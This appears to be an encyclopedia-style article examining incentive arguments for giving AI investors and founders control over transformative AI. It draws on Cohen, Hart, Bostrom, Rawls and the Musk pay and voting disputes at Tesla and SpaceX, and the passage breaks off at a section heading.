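# Incentive Arguments for Giving AI Builders Control, and Their Critics

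## The argument and its terms

According to incentive arguments for giving AI builders control, investors and founders will not pay for or build transformative AI unless they can expect to control it, and this is a good enough reason to let them control it. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy and the distribution of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Builders are the investors who pay for an AI system, the founders who start the companies, and the staff who do most of the engineering. These groups want different things, so a claim that is true of founders may well be false of investors.

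Arguments of this kind are older than AI, and most of them concern pay. In March 1988 Nigel Lawson, then Britain's finance minister, cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Defenders of the cut argued that talented people would produce more if they kept more of their income, and that this would make poor people better off. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991) divided that defence into a moral premise and a factual one. The moral premise is that economic inequalities are just when they make the worst-off people materially better off. The factual premise is that the talented rich produce more at the lower tax rate and that the worst off gain from the extra production.

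Cohen considered only people who earn a lot through skill, and left aside returns on invested capital. The AI version of the argument also has to cover investors, and it changes the reward from money to control.

### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. People will build transformative AI, or build it well, only if investors and founders get a reward for it.
2. No reward short of control is enough.
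3. Building transformative AI leaves everyone better off, including the worst off.
4. An inequality that has this effect is permissible.

So society may give builders control.

One can reject any one of these premises and accept the other three. Someone who thinks that governments or donors would pay for the work, or that researchers would do it out of curiosity or rivalry, rejects premise 1. Many people believe that somebody will build transformative AI whatever the rewards are. Because premise 1 includes the words "or build it well", they can still use the argument if they think that good rewards lead to better work. But then they need a reason to think that the rewards make builders more careful, and not just faster.

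Without premise 2, the argument supports only paying builders generously. Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, has come close to stating that premise outright. Fore (2025), in *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*, reported that Musk wrote in early 2024 that he would prefer to build products outside Tesla unless he had about 25 per cent of its votes. Musk later defended his proposed pay award as a way to secure influence, saying he did not plan to spend the money. He made this defence while shareholders were deciding whether to approve the award, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done.

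How easy premise 3 is to defend depends on the comparison. Perhaps transformative AI would leave everyone better off than no transformative AI at all. It is much harder to show that people would be better off than if the same technology came a few years later, from builders who asked for less. The comparison must also include any harm from the builders' control itself, such as a handful of people making their own position permanent, because the deal on offer is AI under that control. A premise about the benefits of AI in general would not support the conclusion.

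Premise 4, the moral premise, closely resembles John Rawls's difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains that this principle permits departures from strict equality so long as they make the least advantaged materially better off. Cohen accepted a version of the principle but objected to using it to defend incentive pay, because the people who receive the incentives make them necessary through their own choices. A separate doubt, specific to control, is that a principle people find plausible for unequal incomes may not extend to unequal power.

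The conclusion permits society to give builders control but does not require it to. It permits only as much control as premise 2 can show to be necessary, so it matters what "control" covers.

### Control rights and profit rights

Profit rights are rights to part of the money an enterprise earns, with or without a say in its decisions. Control rights are rights to decide what a company or an AI system does. Because an ordinary share in a company includes both, people can easily assume that whoever pays for something must also control it.

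Investors and founders routinely separate control of a company from claims on its profits. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied the contracts for 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 young companies, and found that the parties separately allocated rights to cash, board seats, votes, and claims on assets in a liquidation. Companies can do this with simple tools such as non-voting shares, stock options that carry no vote until the holder has earned them, and agreements about who elects which directors. The AI company Anthropic is a recent example. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, describes one class of shares with the same claim on profits as the shares on sale to the public but no votes except where the law requires them. A single share for the co-founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no claim on profits.

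The economist Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), explains why someone with a good claim on the profits might want control as well. Hart starts from the fact that no contract covers everything that may happen. Somebody has to decide what the contract leaves open, and Hart calls the right to do so the residual control right. An investor with only a share of future profit depends on whoever holds that right, such as a manager who may take a huge salary and leave little profit to share. Hart concludes that a profit share "may not be enough" to persuade the investor. This gives premise 2 some initial plausibility. Hart's argument may have special force for transformative AI, since nobody can write down in advance what people will use such a system for.

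But control comes in very different strengths. In most companies, as Kaplan and Stromberg describe them, the board hires and fires the top managers and approves the general strategy, while shareholders elect directors and vote on some large matters, such as big acquisitions or new rounds of financing. Builders of AI could ask for powers of that familiar kind, or for powers over the AI itself. From weakest to strongest:

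| Form of control | What the holder can do | What still limits the holder |
|---|---|---|
| A minority vote | Vote on directors and some large decisions | Other shareholders, who can outvote the holder |
| A board majority | Replace the chief executive; approve or reject strategy | The law, and any later election that changes the board |
| A veto over releases | Keep an AI system off the market, whatever colleagues want | A veto can stop a system but cannot get one built |
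| The power to set an AI's instructions | Decide what every copy of the system does, refuses to do and puts first | The law, anyone able to revoke the power, and how reliably the system follows instructions |
| Extra weight in the goals of a superintelligent AI | Make one's own wishes count for more than other people's in whatever the AI brings about | Possibly nothing, if nobody can change the system afterwards |

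The order is rough. A board majority can usually block a release too, and a veto ranks higher here only because its holder keeps it even after losing control of the board. The value of a minority vote depends largely on who has the other votes. A holder with a quarter of them can have real influence in a company where thousands of small holders have the rest, which is presumably why Musk asked for about that much. But at Anthropic, public shareholders can together hold up to 49.9 per cent of the votes and still decide almost nothing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

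The last row of the table involves a superintelligent AI, one that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Suppose its designers want it to act on the wishes of everyone affected, and must decide how much weight to give each person's wishes. They could weight everyone equally, or give each builder a thousand times as much weight as anyone else. A builder with that extra weight would never again need to win a vote or give an order, because the system would already be working towards what the builder wanted.

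Evidence about one form of control does not carry over to another. Venture capitalists often insist on board seats, but that is no evidence that they would refuse to invest without influence over a superintelligent AI's goals. Anyone who uses premise 2 therefore has to say which form of control they mean and which builders would refuse to take part without it.

### Incentive, desert and entitlement

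Suppose a founder receives shares worth $2 billion for building an AI system, but would have built the same system just as quickly and carefully for $1 billion. In economics, the participation condition is the requirement that a reward be large enough for someone to take part, and here $1 billion meets it. The other $1 billion is rent, the part of a reward beyond what was needed to get the work done.

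The incentive argument can justify the first billion, if its other premises hold, but not the second. Without the second billion, the founder would still build the system, everyone would still get the benefits, and $1 billion would be left to spend on the people who have least.

The same goes for control. If the founder also receives a majority of the board's seats, but would have gone ahead for the $1 billion without them, the entire board majority is rent and premise 2 is false of this founder. The argument fails whenever the work would have happened without the added control, however useful the work is and however much the founder wants the seats.

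Founders rarely disclose the lowest offer they would accept, and they have a motive to overstate it. Cohen set aside as "bluff" the case of well-paid people who say they will work less if their taxes rise but would in fact work just as hard. In that case the factual premise is false, even if other people sincerely believe it.

Hindsight can also make a necessary reward look excessive. An investor who puts $1 billion into a project with a one-in-ten chance of success needs a $10 billion payout in the good case to break even on average. After a success, ten times the original stake looks lavish, but none of it is rent, because the investor needed the prospect of that payout when deciding whether to invest.

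A separate argument, based on desert, may justify letting the founder in the example keep the second billion. Many people will feel that the founder earned it by doing something extraordinary. Incentive payments are meant to bring about future work, whereas payments for desert reward work already done or under way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly confuse the two, partly because the same payment can be both. Philosophers who defend desert disagree about whether it rests on the value of a person's contribution, the person's effort, or the costs the person bore, but none of these is any smaller if the founder would have accepted half the money.

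A claim of entitlement, by contrast, holds that builders may control an AI system because it is theirs. The idea goes back to John Locke, who thought that people own themselves and can come to own things by mixing their labour with them. In the best-known modern version, which Robert Nozick published in 1974, people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received by a just transfer from someone who was entitled to it. Nozick required that taking possession of an unowned thing not leave others worse off, but owners need not show that their ownership helps the worst off. They also need not deserve what they own. Someone who catches a criminal by accident may be entitled to the reward without deserving it, and the same could be true of a founder who holds a controlling share through a lucky contract.

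The quickest way to tell which argument someone is using is to ask what would defeat it. If the founder would have built the system for half the reward, the incentive argument can't justify the other half, but the arguments from desert and ownership are unaffected. If the founder stole the key ideas from a rival, that would weaken the arguments from desert and ownership, but the incentive argument would still hold as long as this founder was the only person who could finish the system and would refuse to do so without control.

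These arguments also differ in how much inequality they can justify. Cohen pointed out that the ideas of desert and entitlement set no limit on inequality, so either might justify enormous gaps. The incentive argument justifies only the smallest reward that gets the work done. Cohen called it "naked" when people use it without appealing to desert or entitlement, and he observed that its advocates often present this as a strength, because they then need no controversial view about who has earned or owns what. The four premises above are naked in this sense, so the case for control depends on what investors and founders would do without it. If the facts don't support that case, an advocate who replies that the builders have earned control anyway is making a different argument.

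## Why investors and founders might insist on control

According to premise 2, a share of the profits will not bring builders in, however large it is. Investors might insist on control because courts, accounting rules and the company's need for fresh capital may not keep managers honest at a company that has transformative AI. Millions of people buy shares in other companies without expecting any real say because they rely on those protections. Founders may fear that shareholders will throw them out once they have built something powerful, and more money would not prevent that.

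### Hold-up and incomplete contracts

Suppose an investor pays $100 billion for the data centres and electricity needed to train an AI system, and the founder promises 40 per cent of the profits in return. The founder has to offer good terms to get the money, but once it is spent the investor cannot get it back, and the system is worth little without the engineers who understand it. The founder can then threaten that the engineers will leave unless the investor accepts 15 per cent. Economists call this hold-up, the risk that others will rewrite the terms of an investment and take its returns once the investor cannot withdraw it.

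A founder who controls the company may not even have to ask for a larger share of the money. Profit is what remains after a company pays its costs, and the people in charge decide those costs. They can take huge salaries, as in Hart's example, or sell the system's services cheaply to another company they own. A founder with 40 per cent of the shares gets 40 cents of every dollar the company pays out in dividends, but gets the whole dollar if it goes to a company the founder owns outright.

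The gaps that Hart found in every contract are unusually wide in contracts about AI. Before the system exists, the parties can hardly settle whether the company should sell access to it, keep it for internal research or withhold it as too dangerous. A founder could defend any of these choices in good faith, but they would leave the investor with very different returns.

Hart and Sanford Grossman built a theory of ownership on this problem in 1986. They defined owning an asset as holding the residual control right over it. The owner has a stronger position in later bargaining, and so has more reason to put in money and effort at the start. But if the investor can overrule the founder, the founder has less reason to spend years on the project. Grossman and Hart concluded that control should go to the side whose investment matters more to the outcome. In 1990 Hart and John Moore extended the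 theory to employees, and found that someone who is indispensable to an asset should own it. So founders, and perhaps a few star researchers, can claim control on the same grounds as investors.

In 1992, the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modeled a situation closer to that of an AI start-up. An entrepreneur has an idea but no money, and cares about things besides profit, such as pursuing a vision. Later, the company faces a decision that the contract could not specify. If the investor can expect to break even with the entrepreneur in charge, the entrepreneur should stay in charge. If not, control can depend on results, so that the investor takes over only when things go badly, much as a lender can seize a house after missed payments. Giving the investor outright control is the last resort. The venture capital contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg studied broadly fit this pattern,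 with investors taking control when a company does poorly and founders keeping more control as it does better.

This theory supports premise 2 for some investors and not for others. Everything depends on whether a particular investor could break even without control.

### When a share of the profits is enough

A small model makes the condition precise. An investor puts in an amount *I*. With probability *p* the project succeeds and yields profits of *V*, and the founder has promised the investor a share *s* of them. If the investor has no control, the company keeps that promise with probability *q*, and otherwise the investor gets nothing. The investor takes part if the expected payment is at least the required return, *R*:

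*p* × *q* × *s* × *V* ≥ *R*

*R* is larger than *I*, because the investor could have earned something elsewhere in the meantime.

Suppose the chance of success is 0.25, the profits from success would be $2,000 billion, and the investor requires $150 billion. The expected profit is 0.25 × $2,000 billion, or $500 billion, so the investor invests only if *q* × *s* is at least 150/500, or 0.3.

| Promised share of profits | Lowest chance of a kept promise that the investor will accept |
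|---|---|
| 30% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.375 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

If the chance is below 0.3, even all of the profits would not be enough for this investor. If only control would raise the chance, premise 2 is true of this investor.

If the promise has a probability above 0.3 of holding without investor control, the founder can offer the investor a larger share of the profits in place of control. Suppose the probability is 0.6 without investor control and 0.95 with it. The investor then needs 50 per cent of the profits without control, or about 32 per cent with it. A founder who badly wants to stay in charge can offer the extra 18 percentage points. An investor may therefore insist on control only because the share on offer is too small, and in that case premise 2 is false.

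A bigger prize also makes investors more willing to invest without control. If the profits would be $10,000 billion, a 40 per cent share satisfies the investor even when the chance that the promise is kept is only 0.15. This makes it harder to argue both that transformative AI will be extremely valuable and that investors won't fund it without control. The best reply is probably that a bigger prize makes breaking the promise more tempting. If the prize grows fivefold, the investor gains only if the chance of a kept promise falls by less than a factor of five, and nobody knows whether it would.

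Control is only one way to protect investors. The company's need for more money also protects them, and for now it may be the most important protection. Each generation of AI systems has tended to cost more than the last, so a company that cheats its early backers will struggle to pay for the next. Investors can strengthen this protection by investing in stages. But it weakens when the stakes are highest, because a company that already has transformative AI might earn so much that it never needs outside investors again.

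Ordinary company law also protects investors. Shares of the same class normally receive the same dividend, so founders who want a payout have to pay other shareholders too. Shareholders can sue over unfair deals with insiders, and independent directors can refuse to approve them. An investor in a listed company can also sell before needing these protections, but the buyer takes on the risk and will pay less because of it.

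Some investors will also want a veto over new share issues or over deals with the founder's other companies. These control rights are narrow, and an investor could hold all of them and still have no say in which AI systems the company builds or what those systems do. The risk of hold-up therefore usually justifies a few vetoes and perhaps a board seat. It gives no reason to let investors set an AI's instructions, let alone to give their wishes extra weight in a superintelligent AI's goals.

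### Governments and Open Global Investment

So far the danger has come from people inside the company, but a government could also take the profits by nationalising the company or taxing it so heavily that little is left. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this danger seriously in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), a proposal for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In his model, one or more companies would develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. The host government would promise not to seize the companies or single them out for punishing taxes. Bostrom thinks the present situation is already fairly close to this model.

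Bostrom considers a fairer arrangement, an AGI project run by the United Nations, but objects that it "may not be incentive-compatible for current power-holders and potential funders". People who already have money and power would have little reason to support it, so it would probably never happen. By contrast, Bostrom expects open investment to suit the leaders, staff and investors of today's AI companies better than a government takeover would, and to spare governments from having to find vast sums themselves.

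That is a milder claim than premise 2. Bostrom asks which arrangements powerful people would accept, and does not try to show that investors would refuse to invest without control. The proposal separates profit rights from votes. In one illustration, three classes of share all carry a claim on profits, but have one vote, ten votes and 1,000 votes per share respectively. If 1 per cent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1 per cent would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Anyone in the world could then invest while a few founders decided everything. Bostrom says that ideally both profits and votes would be widely spread, but the proposal would still work as a way of raising money if the votes were not.

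Most of the protections Bostrom suggests for investors do not involve control. Officials could make public pledges or write protections for investors into treaties. The company could put data centres and copies of its technology in several countries, so that no single government could seize them all. In the most exotic proposal, a group of countries would hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would keep running only while enough of those countries sent a regular signal. This would give governments a form of control, since a large enough group of them could shut the company down. Private investors would benefit from that control without holding it themselves.

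In Bostrom's account, wide ownership helps protect a company from confiscation. If politicians, pension funds and wealthy people in many countries own shares, they have a reason to oppose it. A company with huge profits and few owners is a tempting target, especially if voters blame it for taking their jobs.

This matters for premise 2 because control over a company does little to protect its profits from a government. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that governments leave the profits alone. Even complete control of the company cannot raise an investor's overall chance of getting paid above 0.7, and in the worked example an investor with a 40 per cent share needs a chance of 0.75. Control would not be enough to persuade this investor to invest. If builders keep control and ownership in a few hands, they may also make government intervention more likely, in which case their demand for control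 would hurt the investors it was supposed to reassure.

Bostrom offers no evidence about what investors would accept, and he says in the preamble to a later version that he does not have a very high level of conviction in the model. The model is useful here mainly as an example of how one can take builders' incentives seriously and still look for reassurance in property law and wide ownership. Bostrom mainly compares private ownership with other realistic options. If the United States nationalised AGI development, nearly 96 per cent of the world's population would have no share in it, and private ownership looks better compared with that than with an ideal world government.

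### If money loses its worth

All of this assumes that profit will still be worth having. In the operating agreement of its for-profit arm, OpenAI warned investors that it might be hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI, and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

We can add this worry to the model by multiplying the expected payment by *m*, which is how much a dollar after transformative AI is worth to the investor relative to a dollar today. In the example, if a future dollar is worth less than 30 cents to the investor, even all of the profits, paid with certainty, are not enough. A rational investor would need some other reward, and control is the obvious candidate. This may be the best argument for premise 2, because it applies even when everyone keeps their promises.

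One reason money might lose its worth is abundance. If AI makes nearly everything cheap, a person with a modest fortune already has whatever money can buy, and a bigger fortune adds little. In Bostrom's extreme example, after a large enough boom, someone with ten solar systems could satisfy most personal wants about as well as someone with 1,000 galaxies. A single owner could make everyone else rich by giving away 0.1 per cent of such a fortune.

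Abundance on this scale would make extra profit nearly worthless as a reward. Even a very small share would pay for a comfortable life, so investors who wanted only comfort would not need control either. Only investors who want things that stay scarce however rich the world becomes would still hold out for control. Bostrom points out that many people do have such wants, like being ahead of others, and that the prospect of a boom may seem too unreal to reassure anyone beforehand. Someone who owned shares and could see them rising might feel more secure.

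Influence over the future is also scarce in this sense. Someone who cares above all about which values shape the next thousand years would not accept solar systems as a substitute, so premise 2 could be literally true for that person. But such an investor would be strange, and other people have an obvious reason to be wary of anyone who will fund AI only in exchange for lasting power over it.

Investors and founders might also insist on control because they fear that the institutions protecting their wealth will break down. Courts might stop enforcing shareholders' claims, or a government with its own powerful AI might ignore those claims. But shareholder votes would then be no safer than dividends, because the same courts enforce both, and a board seat would be useless if company law collapsed. Only power over the AI system itself would survive, so this argument supports only the strongest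 forms of control, which are the hardest to justify to everyone else.

Investors went on to put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI despite the warning, so this fear has not yet stopped people from investing in AI. Perhaps they didn't believe the warning, or planned to sell their shares before it came true.

### Musk's demand at Tesla

Founders can cite a clearer case in Elon Musk, who in January 2024 asked for about 25 per cent of Tesla's votes and threatened to build elsewhere without them. In posts reproduced in *Elon Musk Seeks 25% Voting Control of Tesla to Lead in AI*, he argued that owning a large block of shares was not enough motivation. He noted that the investment firm Fidelity and others owned stakes of similar size and asked, "Why don't they show up for work?" Musk had also sought control of OpenAI in talks in 2017.

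Musk chose 25 per cent of the votes because, he wrote, it would make him influential, but the other shareholders could still override him if they voted two to one against him. That is right if everyone votes, since defeating him would take at least 50 of the other shareholders' 75 percentage points. If he had 15 per cent, it would take 50 of their 85 points, or roughly 1.4 to one. Musk said that a ratio that low would make it too easy for "dubious interests" to take over the company.

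Musk also wrote that he would have been happy with multi-class shares, in which some shares carry more votes than others, but that he had been told a company incorporated in Delaware could not introduce them after listing. If that is right, he wanted votes, and a huge grant of ordinary shares was a way to get them. This makes the money hard to defend under the incentive argument, because if extra votes alone would have kept Musk at Tesla, the dollar value of the shares was rent, meaning pay beyond what was needed to keep him.

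The award that Tesla's board proposed in September 2025 combined the two. Musk would receive stock in 12 portions and no salary. Each portion required Tesla to reach a certain market value and meet a separate target for earnings or products. To collect all the stock, he would have to raise Tesla's value from about $1.5 trillion to $8.5 trillion within ten years. The product targets included 20 million vehicles, a million robotaxis in service and a million humanoid robots. Fore reported that success would take Musk's stake from 13 per cent to nearly 29 per cent.

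On a call with investors in October 2025, Musk connected the award to the robots, saying he did not feel comfortable building a "robot army" at Tesla if shareholders could then remove him. He said he wanted strong influence over it but not control, and that a stake in the mid-20 percent range would be enough because shareholders could still fire him if he went "insane". This is the founder's version of hold-up, in which Musk would put years of work into a powerful technology and other people could then take charge of it. Unlike an investor who fears for the money, he was also worried about what would happen to the robots, and a larger payment would not address that concern.

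Five days later Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders in a letter that without a suitable plan the company ran the risk that Musk "gives up his executive position", and that Tesla could lose significant value as a result (Smith, 2025, *Tesla board chair begs shareholders to green-light Elon Musk’s $1 trillion pay package*). The board argued that the award would keep him committed for at least seven and a half more years. Denholm also told CNBC that the award was less about compensation than about voting influence.

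Tesla shareholders approved Elon Musk's trillion-dollar pay package on 6 November 2025, with about 75 per cent of the vote in the preliminary count. Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, which advise large investors on how to vote, had recommended rejecting it because of its size and because they doubted the board's independence. Other critics noted that Musk could collect hundreds of billions of dollars by meeting only a few of the easier targets. Thomas DiNapoli, who oversees New York State's finances, called it "pay for unchecked power", according to Michigan Public's *Tesla shareholders approve Elon Musk's trillion-dollar pay package* (2025).

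The vote shows that most of the voting shares belonged to people willing to pay a lot to keep Musk. It is less clear that they had to. Denholm's warning was about a risk, not a known plan, and it came from a board that wanted the award to pass. According to the same report, Jensen Huang, who co-founded the AI chip maker Nvidia and still runs it, owned 3.5 per cent of the company and earned about $50 million a year. Nvidia was then the most valuable company in the world, so his stake was worth about $170 billion. Huang stayed with an immense financial reward but nowhere near a controlling vote. His case is weak evidence about Musk, who is a different founder and wants to build robots rather than chips, but it shows that founders don't always need control to do work that AI depends on.

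In January 2024, shortly after Musk's posts, the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick cancelled his 2018 Tesla award, then worth about $56 billion. She found that the board had been too close to Musk. When the board approved the award, he already owned about 22 per cent of Tesla and had no intention of leaving. The directors had never seriously asked whether they needed the award to keep him, so they had not checked how much of it was rent in the incentive argument's sense.

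The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025, mainly because cancelling it had left Musk unpaid for six years of work. That may be a good legal reason, but it is closer to an argument about what he deserved for past work than to one about incentives. It doesn't answer McCormick's question about what Tesla needed to offer in 2018.

Musk's conduct since January 2024 is mixed evidence. He has stayed on as Tesla's chief executive, and the company has kept working on robots and self-driving cars, although he still lacks the votes he asked for. By November 2026 he had met none of the targets in the new award, as Kirkham (2026) reported in *Musk’s pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*. For almost two years he stayed without an approved plan that would give him 25 per cent. He has had the prospect of more votes since November 2025, and a defender of premise 2 can fairly reply that this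 prospect has kept him there since then.

However, much of Musk's AI work did take place outside Tesla. He founded the AI company xAI in 2023, before he made the demand, so founding it was not simply a way of carrying out his threat. In February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That put Musk's chatbot business inside a company where he has far more power than he requested at Tesla.

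### Votes without targets at SpaceX

SpaceX listed its shares in the summer of 2026. The shares sold to the public carry one vote each, and Musk owns most of a second class that carries ten votes each. Shortly before the listing, the board granted Musk new shares, which he can keep only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and meets goals such as settling a million people on Mars. Kirkham found that Musk could vote all of these new shares immediately, even if the goals were never met. They raised his share of the votes to about 85 per cent.

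The incentive argument depends on whether the votes come before or after the work. At Tesla, Musk has to reach targets before he gets the extra votes, so the votes could encourage him to reach them. At SpaceX he already has them and will keep them while he tries, so they can't be a reward for getting people to Mars. He might still have refused to take part without them. But he founded SpaceX, had run it for more than two decades and already owned a large part of it, so it is hard to believe that he would have left over the last few votes. Charles Elson, an expert on corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told Kirkham that the real story was "complete control" and that the pay package was a distraction from it.

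Investors had plenty of warning about Musk's control of SpaceX. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members manage pension and other funds, objected to it in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and the company's board. Musk's class of shares can elect 51 per cent of the directors as long as one such share exists, and the extra votes have no end date. The council asked for one vote per share or, failing that, for the unequal votes to expire within about seven years.

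SpaceX's terms also weakened several protections that investors worried about hold-up might rely on in place of control. The council objected that most shareholder disputes would go to a Texas business court or to compulsory arbitration, and that only holders of at least 3 per cent could sue on the company's behalf. Musk would have no duty to refrain from competing with SpaceX, even though it does substantial business with his other companies.

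Yet the council wrote that it did not doubt SpaceX's ability to attract capital, and suggested only that better terms might make its shares more attractive. Before the listing, Fortune (2026) repeated a press report that the company was seeking about $80 billion. In the model, investors respond to weak protections mainly by paying less for the shares. They stay away only when no price is low enough, which was evidently not the case with SpaceX.

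This counts against premise 2 as a claim about investors, but its weight is limited because SpaceX's investors took less risk than a new AI company's might. SpaceX had an established business in rockets and satellite internet, and buyers of its shares could sell them on any trading day. An investor who pays for most of a new AI company's first data centre, when the company has no customers and there is no market for its shares, takes a much greater risk and might well demand more.

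SpaceX also shows why it is hard to make the argument for investors and founders together. They can't both have the final say over the same decisions. If investors refused to put in money without a majority of the votes, and founders refused to work without one, nobody could fund a company like SpaceX. Each side can hold vetoes, or control can pass from one to the other when results are poor, as in Aghion and Bolton's model. But when a founder holds 85 per cent of the votes, everyone else who put in money has accepted less than control.

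Musk may soon gain a majority of the votes over Tesla's business as well, without having to sell any robots. In October 2026 Tesla and SpaceX each set up a committee to consider a merger, which would create a company worth about $3.5 trillion. Sriram and Roy (2026), in *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom*, reported that Musk had called the idea a good one. Kirkham cites analysts at Barclays who estimated that if SpaceX bought Tesla at current values, Musk would own about 37 per cent of the combined company and have 56 per cent of the votes.

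The companies had not agreed on terms by Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December. Holders of more than half of all Tesla shares would have to approve a deal, as EconoTimes reported in *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Whether such demands from Musk would be fair is a separate moral question. But he said in 2024 and 2025 that about a quarter of the votes was enough for him to keep building AI at Tesla, and that he wanted shareholders to be able to overrule him, which they could not do if he held 56 per cent.

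## What Rawls's difference principle allows

If Musk really would have left Tesla unless he got a quarter of its votes, Premise 2 would be true of him, but other people would still need a moral reason to accept the inequality he was asking for. The best-known reason comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who thought that a just society could let some people have more than others as an incentive. Rawls mostly had income in mind, but he also wrote about authority, and it isn't obvious whether his principles would let builders have more of that too.

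### The two principles and their order

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a book that first came out in 1971, asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or religion. Nobody in this imagined situation, which Rawls called the original position, could tilt the rules in their own favour. Anyone might turn out to be poor or to belong to a small minority, so they would want rules that the worst-placed people could live with. Rawls argued that they would choose two principles:

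1. Each person has "an equal right to the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties" that everyone else can have as well.
2. Social and economic inequalities must (a) be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged" and (b) come only with jobs and offices that everyone has a fair chance to get.

Part (a) is the difference principle. Besides banning discrimination, part (b) requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they come from.

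Rawls's fairly short list of basic liberties includes the right to vote and hold public office, freedom of speech and conscience, protection from assault and arbitrary arrest, and the right to hold personal property. Rawls left out the right to own means of production, which today would presumably include data centres. *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls 1981) also leaves out an equal right for everyone to take part in controlling the means of production. So builders can't claim a basic right to own an AI system, and the public can't claim a basic right to vote in the company that built it. Rawls thought each country should settle such questions based on its own history and circumstances.

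Rawls ranks basic liberties first, fair opportunity second, and the difference principle third. No gain under a lower principle can make up for a breach of a higher one.

### How incentives enter

The example below describes a society with two groups of equal size. The numbers measure what Rawls called primary goods, the things people need whatever they want to do with their lives, such as income and wealth.

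| Arrangement | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Incentives that help everyone | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Incentives that hurt the worse off | 30 | 9 | 39 |

The difference principle compares the worse-off group's numbers, which are 10, 14 and 9. It therefore selects (30, 14), even though the gap between the groups grows from 0 to 16. It rejects (30, 9) because the worse-off group would do better under equality. A utilitarian who added up the benefits would prefer (30, 9) to equality, since the total nearly doubles.

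But (30, 14) is fully just only if society can't do better for the worse-off group. If society could reach (24, 17) by paying the better-off group less, the higher incomes at (30, 14) are excessive, and Rawls calls such a scheme unjust. If it could reach (36, 15) by paying the better-off group more, (30, 14) is just but not the best just arrangement. Rawls thought paying the better-off group too much was a worse fault than paying it too little.

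The excess is rent in the sense used earlier. The awkward case is a founder who could work for 24 but refuses to, and Cohen's objection to Rawls begins with that case.

In (30, 10), the better-off group gains and nobody else does. Cohen pointed out that Rawls's wording is ambiguous about such harmless inequalities, and chose to read him as allowing them. Rawls expected the case to hardly ever arise, because when some people stand to gain a great deal, there is nearly always a way to pass some of it on to others. A tax would do this for an AI company with trillions in profits.

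Rawls illustrates incentives with the entrepreneur, who has better prospects than an unskilled labourer. He suggested that these prospects might speed up innovation and so help the labourer, but declined to say whether they do. He argued that "something of this kind must be argued" before the inequality can count as just. Anyone who uses the principle to defend giving builders control therefore has to supply evidence for premises 1 to 3.

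Rawls discusses investors in a later passage about the economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes thought that the newly rich of the nineteenth century built up so much capital because they preferred the power of investing to the pleasure of spending. Rawls accepted that this could in principle justify their wealth, but only if the workers of that time would have been even worse off under any other arrangement. Benefits to later generations were not enough. In the same way, a cure that AI delivers in 2100 would not by itself justify making today's poorest people worse off.

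Rawls himself raised the objection that the difference principle seems to let the rich gain a billion dollars as long as the poorest gain a penny. He replied that such cases don't arise in practice. He wrote that in a competitive economy with open positions and spreading education, "great disparities will not long persist".

It was reasonable to expect competition to keep gaps in income and wealth small in an economy where educated people compete for well-paid work. That expectation is much less safe if AI does most of that work and the leading company can use its own systems to stay ahead. If competition no longer keeps the gaps small, the principles Rawls ranks above the difference principle have to limit them directly. Leary (2022) argues in *Incentives, structures and ethos* that Cohen overlooked how far those principles already restrict income and wealth. Rawls did limit the gains of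 the best-off group, even where the difference principle would allow more, because larger gains could have "unjust effects on the political system".

### The case for counting control as an economic good

Builders can find support in Rawls's text, which applies the second principle to income and wealth and also to "the design of organizations that make use of differences in authority and responsibility". His 1981 list of primary goods includes the "powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility", separately from the basic liberties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* also interprets the difference principle as covering powers of office as well as money.

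On this reading, a founder's board majority is like a surgeon's authority over an operating theatre. Some people have more say because the work goes better that way, and this inequality is just if it helps the people who have least. Rawls mentioned the powers of legislators and judges as inequalities that could benefit everyone.

But if authority is a primary good, the worst-off people can also lose some of it, and that loss counts against the builders. Suppose a person in the worst-off group starts with an income of 10 and 5 units of authority over matters that affect them, such as a say in their work. Under the builders' control, the income rises to 14 and the authority falls to 2. If each unit of authority is worth *w* units of income to this person, the change is an improvement only if:

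14 + 2*w* > 10 + 5*w*

This holds when *w* is below 4/3. A builder who mentions only the rise in income has left out half of the calculation. Rawls gave no value for *w*. He said we should ask which mix of goods a typical member of the least advantaged group would rationally prefer, and admitted that the answer would rest on intuition.

Rawls's principles also apply only to general rules and institutions, not to the division of particular goods among people "who may be identified by their proper names". So Tesla's shareholders can't use the difference principle to decide whether to give Musk 25 per cent of the votes. It can help in judging a law that lets all founders keep majority control after selling most of their shares, but that requires evidence about founders in general, not just one founder's threat to leave.

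### The case for counting control as political power

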